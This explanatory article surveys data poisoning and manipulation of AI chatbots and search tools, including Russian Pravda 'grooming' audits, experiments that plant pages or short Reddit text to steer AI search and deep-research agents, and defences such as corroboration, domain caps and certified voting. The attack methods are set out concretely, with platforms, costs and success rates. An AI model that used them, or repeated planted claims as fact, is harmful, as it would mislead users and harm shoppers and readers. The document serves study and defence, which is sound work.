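*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported much lower figures. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through the ordinary web interfaces. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Every prompt asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. The researchers checked by hand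 whether each answer supported the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited Pravda. Of those 34, four used the citation to support the claim. Most of the others expressed doubt about the claim or linked it to disinformation, but ten presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one warned that the site itself was known for disinformation.

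### How the choice of questions changes the result

Alyukov and colleagues used three kinds of question. Some were about broad Kremlin claims that mainstream media had often debunked, some came from NewsGuard's audit, and some were based closely on stories the researchers had found only on Pravda sites. The table shows how often the answers cited Pravda.

| Kind of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
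|---|---|---|---|
| General (3 questions) | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| From NewsGuard (5) | Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump? | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Specific (5) | Are US laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The citation rate also varied by chatbot. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, and Grok-2 gave the other six. All 28 of Copilot's were among its 32 answers to four of the questions. An auditor who had tested only Copilot on only those four questions would have reported a citation rate of 88%, while one who had asked only the general questions would have reported zero.

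But the choice of questions doesn't fully explain the gap between the two audits. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard questions, they would make up 13% of the answers to those questions, well below NewsGuard's 33%. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, and Alyukov and colleagues say it used prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also criticise it for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, which outsiders would need to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

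They add that NewsGuard confused repeating a false claim with mentioning one to debunk it. This is less convincing, because The Decoder's breakdown lists debunked claims separately, although the scorers may still have misclassified some answers.

The Misinformation Review study has its own weaknesses. Chatbots usually gave much the same answer when asked again, so the 96 answers to general questions are closer to three independent pieces of evidence than to 96. Repeating a Kremlin claim was also largely unrelated to citing Pravda. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited the network. It may have learned the claims from other sources or guessed "yes".

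*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025), a larger test of citations, supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave 100 claims on five topics to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat, with web search always on. The 20 claims about the war in Ukraine all came from Russian disinformation campaigns. For these claims, the assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as Pravda.

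These were a small part of the assistants' citations. Unreliable sites made up between 1.5% (Perplexity) and 4.6% (GPT-4o) of the rated sources on the war. GPT-5 cited a smaller share of unreliable sources in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons longer before answering (0.8%, compared with 3.0% without it). The researchers also wrote some prompts as a fact-checker and others as someone who already believed the claim. Across all topics, GPT-4o cited a slightly larger share of unreliable sources for the believer (2.7%) than for the fact-checker (1.8%), but the margins of error overlap.

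### Whether data voids rule out grooming

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, topics on which so little has been published that a few pages can dominate search results. When a user asks about biological laboratories in Armenia, the search may find little except Pravda's stories, so the chatbot uses them. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda would also have appeared in answers to general questions. They conclude that the main problem may be the lack of good reporting on obscure topics rather than foreign manipulation.

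The pattern they found is consistent with VIGINUM's search tests, but it doesn't rule out grooming, because a data void explains why a chatbot found a page, not why somebody published it. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day would likely do best on questions that nobody else has covered. The researchers chose their specific questions because the stories appeared only on Pravda sites, so the network itself had supplied the pages that filled the void.

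Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does. A campaign aimed at gaps would concentrate on obscure topics, while Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a reasonable argument against careful targeting, but some articles from a network that copies everything will fall into gaps anyway.

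Part of the disagreement is about the word "grooming". Neither audit provides evidence that Pravda has changed what models learn in training, but both found that it gets into search results at least sometimes, which would count as grooming under a broader definition. The practical effect of appearing in search results would depend on how often people ask these narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues think such questions are rare and want AI companies to publish combined data on how people use chatbots, which would help settle the point.

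They also warn against exaggerating the threat. Russian campaigns often overstate their own influence to justify their budgets, and alarm about disinformation can reduce people's trust in accurate news.

### Separating training from retrieval

The simplest way to test what the models had learned about these claims in training would be to ask the same questions with web search on and off. Alyukov and colleagues left search on its default setting, which let each chatbot decide whether to use it, and Vykopal and colleagues forced it on, so neither study can show what the models had learned.

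Common Crawl held few English Pravda pages in late 2024, so it could have supplied very little of the network's text to the chatbots that NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues tested the following spring. Search is a more likely source for most of the Pravda material in those chatbots' answers. But this evidence is indirect. Developers also run their own crawlers, and a model could have learned a claim from an article that Pravda copied.

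For its 2026 audit, DFRLab tried to test directly whether a model had been trained on propaganda articles. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without instruction tuning, the first sentence of a known article and checked whether the model could continue the text. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of Pravda's articles appeared, so DFRLab tested other propaganda instead.

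| Material | In Common Crawl? | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, on "biolabs" in Ukraine | Yes, at least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Yes, nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites | Only empty pages, in those DFRLab checked | No |
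| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release about a documentary | Yes | Almost word for word |

The Glassbridge articles failed, as many online adverts do, because the sites load their text with code that Common Crawl doesn't run. Press releases on Glassbridge sites didn't depend on that code. The results for Reliable Russian News show that a model won't necessarily memorise a text that is in the archive. They don't prove that Meta filtered the text out, because a model can learn from a document without being able to recite it.

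DFRLab says that full retraining is the only way to fix a model that has learned harmful content, whereas a developer can block a site from search at any time. The experiments on planted preferences suggest that the claim about retraining is too strong, since later training on clean data removed much of the preferences' effect. The claim could still be true of some backdoors.

Researchers can also look for the network in filtered training sets, which are closer to what models learn from than the raw crawl. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a system for searching the full text of such datasets, including FineWeb, and uses the Pravda network as an example of why such a system is needed. Comparing the number of Pravda pages in FineWeb with the 40,000 in Common Crawl would show how many get past at least one developer's filters.

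### What official state media show about training

The best evidence that government propaganda can influence models through training comes from China. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual training set, for text that matched material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The search found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number that matched text from Chinese Wikipedia.

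They then gave Llama 2, an older Meta model, extra training on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models could also complete 3 to 10% of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later reported higher rates for newer models.

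This makes grooming through training more plausible, but the experiment's conditions made an effect more likely. The 6,400 documents came in a separate round of training at the end, so ordinary text didn't dilute them as it would dilute Pravda's pages in a full training run. China's state media also have far more text in Chinese training data than Pravda has been shown to have in English.

Official Russian outlets are a closer comparison. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages from state and public media in FineWeb and its multilingual version. Russia had 8.26 million pages in the English set, all from state-controlled outlets, and only the United States had more. State and public media never made up more than about 0.6% of English pages, but their share was much higher in some smaller languages, including Belarusian (7.8%) and Uyghur (17.8%).

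Among English pages from state and public media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly because independent broadcasters had begun to block crawlers and most controlled outlets had not. The figures depend on how researchers classify outlets; with 2022 ratings, the share rose from 33% to 82%. Publishers who withdraw their pages to protect their work may be leaving data voids in training sets for propagandists to fill.

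To test retrieval separately, Li, Haider and colleagues asked models about territorial disputes and supplied articles from one country's state media. The answers moved towards that country's claims, and articles in English, which mostly address foreign readers, had the strongest effect. Because the researchers chose the articles, the experiment shows what happens after a chatbot retrieves propaganda but not how often chatbots retrieve it.

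At least one developer has excluded the Pravda network from its training data without waiting for proof that the network affects training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual model, describes removing the network and domains under EU sanctions, and filtering Russian text by topic. The model's developers believed they were the first to use such an approach in training. Removing the network loses little information, because its sites contain no original reporting. But the same stories remain on the Telegram channels and news sites that Pravda copies.

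## Pages written to steer AI search answers

The Pravda network published millions of articles, but an AI search tool can repeat a false claim that appears on only one page. Marketers call the practice of getting pages into AI answers generative engine optimisation (GEO), by analogy with search engine optimisation (SEO).

### From a question to a cited answer

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) outline how AI search tools usually work. With some detail added about where each signal enters, the steps are:

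1. The tool rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries.
2. A search engine looks up the queries in its index and returns candidate pages. Links and domain reputation can affect the ranking here, along with how well each page's text matches the query.
3. The tool merges the lists if there are several, and a second model, called a reranker, scores the candidates for relevance and credibility.
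4. A language model reads passages from the best-placed pages. The wording of the passages has most of its influence at this step.
5. The model writes an answer and attaches links to some of the pages.

An AI search tool can exclude a page at any step. It may also link to a page without using its claims, or use the claims without linking to the page, so a study's success rate depends on which of these outcomes it counts as success.

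A common way to merge lists is reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only a page's position in each list:

score(page) = sum over all lists of 1 ÷ (60 + position in the list)

A page gets no points from a list that doesn't include it. The number 60 is conventional and keeps first place from counting for much more than second. In the invented example below, one list ranks pages by matching words and the other by similar meaning.

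| Page | Position by words | Position by meaning | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted blog post | 2 | 2 | 0.0323 |
| Encyclopedia entry | 4 | 1 | 0.0320 |
| Newspaper article | 1 | 5 | 0.0318 |
| Shop | 5 | 4 | 0.0310 |
| Forum thread | 3 | not listed | 0.0159 |

The planted post comes first in the merged results even though it tops neither list. The formula also doesn't account for how well a page matched the query, so the best of three poor pages gets the same score as the best of a thousand good ones. In a data void, a new page can therefore come near the top of every list. The researchers below who tested commercial tools couldn't see how those tools merge their results.

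### A champion hot-dog eater

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how little it takes to change an AI tool's answer, as he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. After a tip that people were manipulating AI tools just by publishing articles on their own sites, he published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular among technology journalists and ranked them by the results of a supposed contest in South Dakota.

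ChatGPT and Google's AI tools then repeated the false ranking. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that the trick took about 20 minutes and that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the topic.

The claim was easy to plant because nobody had ranked journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, so neither the search results nor the model's training would have contradicted Germain. By contrast, someone who invents a height for the Eiffel Tower has to compete with thousands of pages that give the right one, and the model has probably learned the right one in training. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions about false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives, which fact-checkers had already written about.

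Germain showed that the trick can work, but one success doesn't show how often it fails. The same limit applies to a test by the marketer Deana Burke, who invented a deodorant brand. it-daily's *Into ChatGPT's Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work* reports that she bought a domain for $11.25 and built a three-page site in about an hour, including a page comparing ingredients for sensitive skin. She also published an article on the newsletter service Substack. Three weeks later, according to MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026), ChatGPT and other chatbots were recommending the deodorant, sometimes ahead of brands in clinical trials. Influencing a product recommendation is harder than influencing a hot-dog ranking because real deodorants compete for the place, though fewer compete when the question is about sensitive skin.

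Criminals have used similar gaps. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and stopped operating as a separate business, but shoppers kept looking for its website. Android Authority, citing the Guardian, reports that fraudsters built copies of its website, which then appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. People who ordered from the fake shops lost money and exposed their card details.

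### Fifty-six invented stories

For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to Germain's with 56 harmless invented stories, such as a claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They published one page about each story and included made-up names or figures that they could recognise in an answer. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every story, once each in a neutral, excited and sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers.

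The planted page succeeded in 31% of the answers. In nearly all of these, the tool used the page's content and linked to it. In a few, it did only one of the two. Success depended mostly on where the page was:

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A domain more than six years old, with links from other sites | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| A new site that the researchers submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
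| A new site left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are based on 135 answers. A page can't affect AI search answers until a search engine has indexed it, which may take a long time for a new site with no links to it. But submitting a page to Google is free, and for ChatGPT it worked about as well as having an old domain.

Success also depended on the kind of story. Stories attached to a recent event had about 3.6 times the average odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Questions that assumed a conspiracy, such as why governments use 5G towers to push people into the countryside, had 0.29 times the average odds. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages and that loaded questions may make the models more cautious, but they didn't test either explanation.

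The writing on the planted pages made no clear difference to how well they did. The researchers first studied which existing pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited. Pages with accurate technical terms had 2.3 times the odds of retrieval, and pages with statistics had 2.1 times the odds, while pages with fluent prose had lower odds. The researchers then built five promising features, including statistics and links to sources, into 46 of their planted pages and left them out of the other ten. The two groups did about equally well. With only ten pages in the second group, the test could rule out a doubling of the odds but not a smaller benefit.

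Sounding doubtful did little to protect users. The planted page succeeded in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% to neutral ones and 34% to excited ones, and these differences could be due to chance. Adding two more phrases from the planted page to a neutral question raised ChatGPT's rate from 29% to 39%.

Even the neutral questions contained the invented term or claim. Guerra and colleagues assume that somebody has persuaded the user to look it up, for example by praising an invented supplement in a parents' forum. Their results therefore apply to a parent who asks whether that supplement is safe, not to one who asks which supplements are safe for children. Burke's deodorant is evidence that a planted page can sometimes reach people who ask a broader question, but it's only one case.

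### Posting where the tools already look

Instead of getting a new domain indexed, a site owner can post on a site that AI search tools already cite. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues looked for such sites by putting 120 questions to ten tools. The tools were ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese services, and their answers contained 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited domains received 70.8% of the citations on Wenxin, made by the Chinese company Baidu, and 20.5% on DeepSeek, where citations were least concentrated.

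Some tools also seem to favour their owners' sites. Baidu's domains received 24.4% of the citations from its tool, Wenxin, almost 14 times their share on the other tools. ByteDance's domains did about as well on its tool, Doubao.

On average, ordinary users can publish on about eight of the ten domains that an AI search tool cites most, although the pages the tools cited may have come from the sites' own staff. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 such platforms. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay.

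They then published 27 articles about three subjects on nine platforms, eight of them from this group of 22, and asked all ten tools about those subjects for a week. The last two columns below count only the answers a tool gave from the day it first cited one of the articles.

| Subject | Tools that cited an article | Answers with a citation | Share with a citation | Share repeating a planted detail |
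|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on a widely discussed question | 3 of 10 | 16 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 31 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

These shares look high partly because they exclude every tool that never cited an article. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% contained a citation and 7.5% contained a planted detail. If the answers were divided evenly among the three subjects, about 39% of those on the invented concept cited an article, compared with 9% for the product and 5% for the opinion.

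The product's weak result shows that a new name isn't enough to steer AI search answers. Nobody had written about the product before, but the researchers asked for comparisons and buying advice, and those questions could be answered with information about real products. The three subjects differed in several ways, so Liu and colleagues can't say which difference caused the gap.

The method worked on more than one subject. The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, from food to entertainment, with three posts on each. Posts on nine of the ten topics affected at least some answers, and 32.4% of the 2,100 answers cited a post. Depending on the topic, anywhere from none to eight of the tools cited a post.

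Where they posted mattered more than how much they posted. For five little-known places, they put one article on a frequently cited platform and a matching one on a platform that the tools rarely or never cited. The article on the frequently cited platform always showed up earlier. The best of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 posts before any tool cited one, and a self-hosted WordPress site was still not cited after 40 posts and a week of waiting.

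Germain, however, succeeded with one article on his own site. Guerra and colleagues' results suggest this is because a working journalist's site is probably older than a test site and search engines have probably already indexed it. Liu and colleagues also waited only a week, while Burke's deodorant took three weeks.

Posting more articles on a favoured platform helped a little. Topics with one article on the Chinese portal Sohu received 24 citations and topics with 20 articles received 128, which is about five times as many citations for 20 times as many articles. Each number of articles was tested on a different topic, so differences between the topics may explain some of the increase.

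Anyone can also pay for this service. Liu and colleagues posed as researchers who wanted publicity for a new paper and paid a GEO seller $14 to promote an imaging method they had made up. Within 28 minutes, the seller had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated invented details that no tool had mentioned before the purchase. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, so it doesn't show how often such sellers succeed.

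### Thirteen words on a busy page

An attacker doesn't even need a whole page. Deep-research agents are AI tools that run many searches on a question and write a long report with sources. So many searches ought to make any one page less important, but in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found the same few pages coming up again and again. They measured this with

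recurrence = related questions for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ all related questions

An open-source agent called OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group comparing products. Pages that users can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17 to 23% of what three open-source agents retrieved across 176 questions.

With reciprocal rank fusion, an attacker can gain a lot by getting the same page to rank for several queries. A page that ranks fifth for three queries scores 3 ÷ 65, or 0.046, while a page that ranks first for one query and doesn't appear for the other two scores 0.016.

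To test an attack without altering real sites, the researchers intercepted the agents' search results and added a short text to one of them. In one example, a 12-word sentence added to a Reddit result recommended an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, as the best Mexican food near Austin. The agent's report then described the restaurant as "highly recommended" and linked to the Reddit thread.

When the attackers' text was as short as 13 words, searches returned the altered result in 57 to 76% of runs. When the agent received that result, its report named the attacker's product or business 38 to 51% of the time, which works out to between 22 and 39% of all runs. According to the paper's abstract, however, 38 to 51% of all reports cited the text, which would make the attack stronger. When the researchers added the text to a full Reddit thread instead of a search snippet, it made up at most 4%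 of the thread, and 30 to 53% of the reports that could have used it did.

A real attacker would face obstacles that this set-up removes. Moderators might delete the comment, and a search engine might choose a different part of the thread for its snippet. The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without posting on the live web, but 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research were to pages that users can write on.

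After early publicity about the research, the moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that people were targeting the forum and changed its rules. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 risky questions about supplements through their simulation. Altering one page made the agents recommend an invented compound in 10% of cases.

### Hiding a page from search

An attacker could also try to leave a claim unopposed by hiding the page that refutes it. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) mainly tried to make pages harder to find. The radio programme Marketplace discussed the study alongside Burke's deodorant, and people could easily mistake the study's method for another way of promoting products.

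Many search systems turn the query and each document into embeddings and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Li and colleagues added ten tokens to the end of a document to move its embedding away from those of the questions people would ask about it. They chose the tokens using a small public model, without knowing the real questions or having access to the system they were attacking.

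They tested this on seven open retrieval models, with questions on economics, psychology, biology and robotics. For the most affected model, the share of relevant documents among the first 50 results fell from 44.2% to 37.5%. The drop was smaller but clear for five others, and the seventh hardly changed (33.3% to 32.9%). Users could usually still have found a page that refutes a false claim.

Promoting a page this way worked even less well. Reversing the method to push one unrelated document into the results increased the share of questions for which that document ranked in the first 50 from 0.2% to 0.6%. These were benchmark tests, and a commercial search engine also uses links, reputation and other signals that ten extra tokens wouldn't change.

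### Where optimisation becomes deception

Writing a page for AI tools to use isn't deceptive in itself. A company that adds sources, accurate terms and real test results to its product page may get more citations and also helps its readers. Google's spam policies have long allowed this kind of work and prohibited pages that exist mainly to manipulate rankings. In March 2024, Google extended them to "scaled content abuse", which means producing many unhelpful pages to win search traffic, whether people or software write them. It also banned buying expired domains to exploit their reputation. Google can rank offending pages lower or remove them.

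A rule about scale suits a network like Pravda better than it suits Germain's article, which was one page on a real person's site. The article was deceptive because its content was false, and a search engine can't easily detect false content when no other page covers the subject.

The sites that carry the posts also have rules about how accounts can be used. Liu and colleagues opened accounts by hand and posted in the normal way. They note that commercial GEO sellers often build up accounts in advance, coordinate posts across them and fake engagement, which may break those rules. The accounts in the researchers' $14 purchase had previously posted about unrelated businesses.

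Most of the evidence on how AI companies deal with manipulation concerns their responses to complaints. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten services. Six, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI, acknowledged the report and said they would consider its recommendations. Talk Android's *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results* says that some of the fake shops reportedly disappeared from ChatGPT's results after someone told OpenAI about them. Removing the shops this way helps later shoppers, but it depends on someone noticing the fraud and reporting it.

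Figures from marketing firms are mainly useful for suggesting what to test properly. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry analysis of four billion citations in which Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. In Liu and colleagues' smaller but better documented sample, Reddit was the most cited site on Google AI, but ChatGPT cited Wikipedia most and Perplexity cited YouTube most. The two samples used different questions at different times, and a client who pays for Reddit posts because of the first analysis may not get the citations they expect.

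Makosiewicz (2025) describes another marketing test in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. He invented a luxury paperweight company and spread three false stories about it. Most of the eight AI products he tested repeated some of the stories, even though the company's own site denied them. He concluded that "the most detailed story wins". PPC Land reports an objection from a critic named Montti, who pointed out that the company had no history or outside recognition. The denial was therefore as invented as the stories, and there was no true account for the tools to find. The objection is good, but the test still shows what could happen to a real new business whose own site is the only reliable source about it.

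### Asking for a second source

Ranking spam lower can't stop a page that doesn't look like spam, so AI search tools also need ways to judge claims that appear on very few pages. One way is to require corroboration, stating a claim as fact only if independent sources support it. This would have stopped Germain's article and all 56 of Guerra and colleagues' stories, since each appeared on only one page.

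Agreement between sites is stronger evidence when the sites are independent. Suppose two sites each get a certain kind of claim wrong 10% of the time. If they make their mistakes separately, both will be wrong together about 1% of the time. If one copies the other, both will be wrong 10% of the time. The $14 purchase put the same invented method on five sites, so a tool that only counted domains would have found plenty of support for it.

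A tool could instead look for signs of a common origin, such as nearly identical text, posts published within minutes of one another, or accounts that suddenly change subject. Liu and colleagues list these signs but haven't tested them, and they warn that an ordinary press campaign can look much the same. They also say that a single page is never enough to prove that somebody paid for it. Zhang and colleagues tested simple detectors on their agents' input and output text, but the detectors didn't reliably identify planted text. Removing every page that users can write on blocked the attack but made the reports worse.

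Requiring corroboration also puts some honest publishers at a disadvantage. A small town's council may be the only source for its bus timetable, and the first newspaper to report an accident has no other source to confirm its report. A sensible tool would require more corroboration when a mistake could do harm, as with claims about a supplement or an online shop, and accept a single source for a bus timetable.

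The age of a source is a weaker test. It would have excluded Burke's new domain, but Guerra and colleagues did best with a domain more than six years old. An attacker can also buy an old domain that has expired. A post on Reddit or Sohu appears under a domain that is decades old, so the tools would have to consider the age of the post and the account. Discounting new posts would slow attackers such as the GEO seller, who got a citation within about an hour. It would also make the tools worse at answering questions about the news, where users most need recent pages.

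AI search tools should at least check that their sources still exist. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 of their articles on day 11 of a longer test, and Doubao was still citing the deleted articles on the invented concept four days later. Even if a site removes a false post promptly, the post may not disappear from AI answers.

A tool can warn users when it finds only one source for a claim. Of the 149 answers that used or cited the pages planted by Guerra and colleagues, only 40 (27%) included a warning or an expression of doubt. Sceptical questions got a warning 41% of the time and neutral ones only 16%, so users who had no suspicions were the least likely to be warned. A tool could avoid depending on the user's tone by counting the independent sources for each claim and telling the user whenever there is only one. The warning should be specific, for example that a single shop's website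 is the only evidence for a product, because users would soon learn to ignore a general caution attached to every answer.

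## Defending a whole curation pipeline

Most of the defences described so far protect a single signal. TrustRank deals with link farms, for example, and content hashes reveal altered files. An attacker who can't beat one defence can try another route, so a developer also needs measures that work across the whole pipeline.

### Checks that fail together

Suppose a developer runs every page through three checks, and each check passes 10% of attack pages. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the share of attack pages that passes all three is

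0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If a pipeline has three independent checks that each let through 10% of attack pages, about 10 out of 10,000 attack pages will pass all three. But if one trick works on all three checks, the same 10% of pages may pass every time. The second and third checks would then block nothing more, and 1,000 pages would get in.

To find out how dependent the checks are, the developer can run a set of attack pages through all of them and calculate

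dependence = share that passes every check ÷ product of the shares that pass each check

A result near 1 suggests independence. In the example, complete dependence gives 0.1 ÷ 0.001, or 100. The developer should also test whether pages rewritten to pass the first check are now more likely to pass the second. If the second check's pass rate rises from 10% to 40%, the same rewriting helps pages pass both checks.

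The available evidence comes from ordinary pages. Ostendorff scored 462,494 documents with twelve classifiers and compared the rankings. Scores from DCLM's classifier and one of Nvidia's quality classifiers had a correlation of −0.459, so pages that ranked high with one tended to rank low with the other. Text scores correlated weakly with the two link scores, with correlations from −0.086 to 0.207.

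These figures suggest which checks to pair, but they don't measure how a pair would perform under attack. Two classifiers may score ordinary pages differently and still both give high scores to pages that use the same trick. Language may explain part of the difference in scores, since DCLM's classifier favours non-English sites and Nvidia's favours English ones. A developer who keeps only English pages should therefore measure the correlation on English pages alone.

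Even independent checks offer limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each draft has a 0.1% chance of passing, an attacker who tests 1,000 drafts has a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Software can write 1,000 drafts cheaply, so text classifiers work better alongside signals that take money or time to change.

Combining checks also removes honest pages. If a developer keeps only pages in the top 10% on both of two scores, 1% of pages qualify when the scores are independent, and fewer when they are negatively correlated. The developer would have to loosen each threshold to keep enough text, which would also let in more attack pages.

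### Five documents per domain

A developer can also limit how much any one site contributes. The costs below assume a limit of five documents per domain and a price of $10 a year for a domain name. They leave out hosting, writing and any links the sites need to attract a crawler.

| What the attacker wants in the training set | Documents | Domains | Cost of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for the gibberish backdoor | 250 | 50 | $500 |
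| A larger campaign | 10,000 | 2,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.001% of 10 trillion tokens | 100,000 | 20,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.01% of 10 trillion tokens | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | $2 million |

The last two rows assume 1,000 tokens per document. An attacker could reduce the cost by writing longer documents, so the developer should limit tokens as well.

The limit hinders mass persuasion more than small backdoors because the two seem to need different amounts of text. The gibberish backdoor needed about 250 documents regardless of the training set's size, and almost anyone can afford $500. If changing a model's opinions takes a fixed share of the training data, the cost grows with the training set. A large campaign is also easier to detect, because someone who registers thousands of domains is likely to reuse servers, page templates or registration details.

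DFRLab found roughly 40,000 English pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl. A cap would reduce them to five, because the network's newer sites share one domain. It would do little against planted comments, because each comment counts toward the cap for the site where it appears and the attacker doesn't need to register a domain.

Honest publishers would lose a great deal of text under such a strict limit. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined OpenWebText, an attempt to rebuild GPT-2's training data, and found that 1% of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC alone supplied 116,000 documents, or 1.5%, which implies a total of about 7.7 million. With a limit of five documents per domain, the BBC would keep five and the whole collection would keep at most 1.56 million, about a fifth of its original size.

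A more practical rule would give new domains a small allowance and raise it as they build a track record. This would make old domains more valuable to attackers, so the developer would also have to watch for ownership changes. None of the studies discussed so far tested a cap against an attack, so its benefits and drawbacks remain estimates.

### Guarantees from voting models

Caps leave small backdoors affordable. Another kind of defence can guarantee that a small number of planted documents won't change a model's answer. The basic version comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* by Levine and Feizi (2020) and works as follows:

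1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of many separate groups, called shards.
2. The developer trains one model on each shard.
3. All the models vote on each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Each planted example enters only one shard, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and reduces the winner's lead by two. The answer is therefore safe against k added or removed examples if

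winner's votes − runner-up's votes ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose 20 models vote and the top two answers get 12 and 6 votes. The first answer is safe against two planted examples, which could at most make the vote 10 to 8, but three could produce a tie. The guarantee holds whatever the planted examples contain, so an attacker gains nothing by adapting them to the defence.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on image recognition. For at least half of the test images of handwritten digits, they could guarantee the answer against more than 500 planted images. For CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the guarantee held against nine. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) refined the method but raised the share of images with a guarantee by less than five percentage points.

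The main obstacle is that every model needs enough data to learn its task. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) estimates the largest workable number of models by dividing the dataset's size by the amount of data one model needs. More efficient voting may not help much. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, this kind of defence is close to the best possible when its models need as little data as possible to learn.

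The obstacle is severe in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. A guarantee against 250 planted documents requires a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 models that all agree. If a developer divided 10 trillion tokens among them, each would get about 20 billion, less than half of what Graf and colleagues used for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by commercial standards. The developer would also have to run all 501 models to answer each question.

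Text is also harder to certify than image labels. A chatbot writes one token at a time, and a change to an early token affects everything after it. Many changes are also harmless, such as starting an answer with "To clean" instead of "You should clean". *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means an attacker can't change the output at all, and validity means an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output.

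Validity is often easier to guarantee. In the example with 20 models, suppose the other two votes went to a harmful answer. The winning answer is certain to survive only up to two planted examples. But even with four, the harmful answer would still lose to it by 8 votes to 6, because the harmful answer started with only two.

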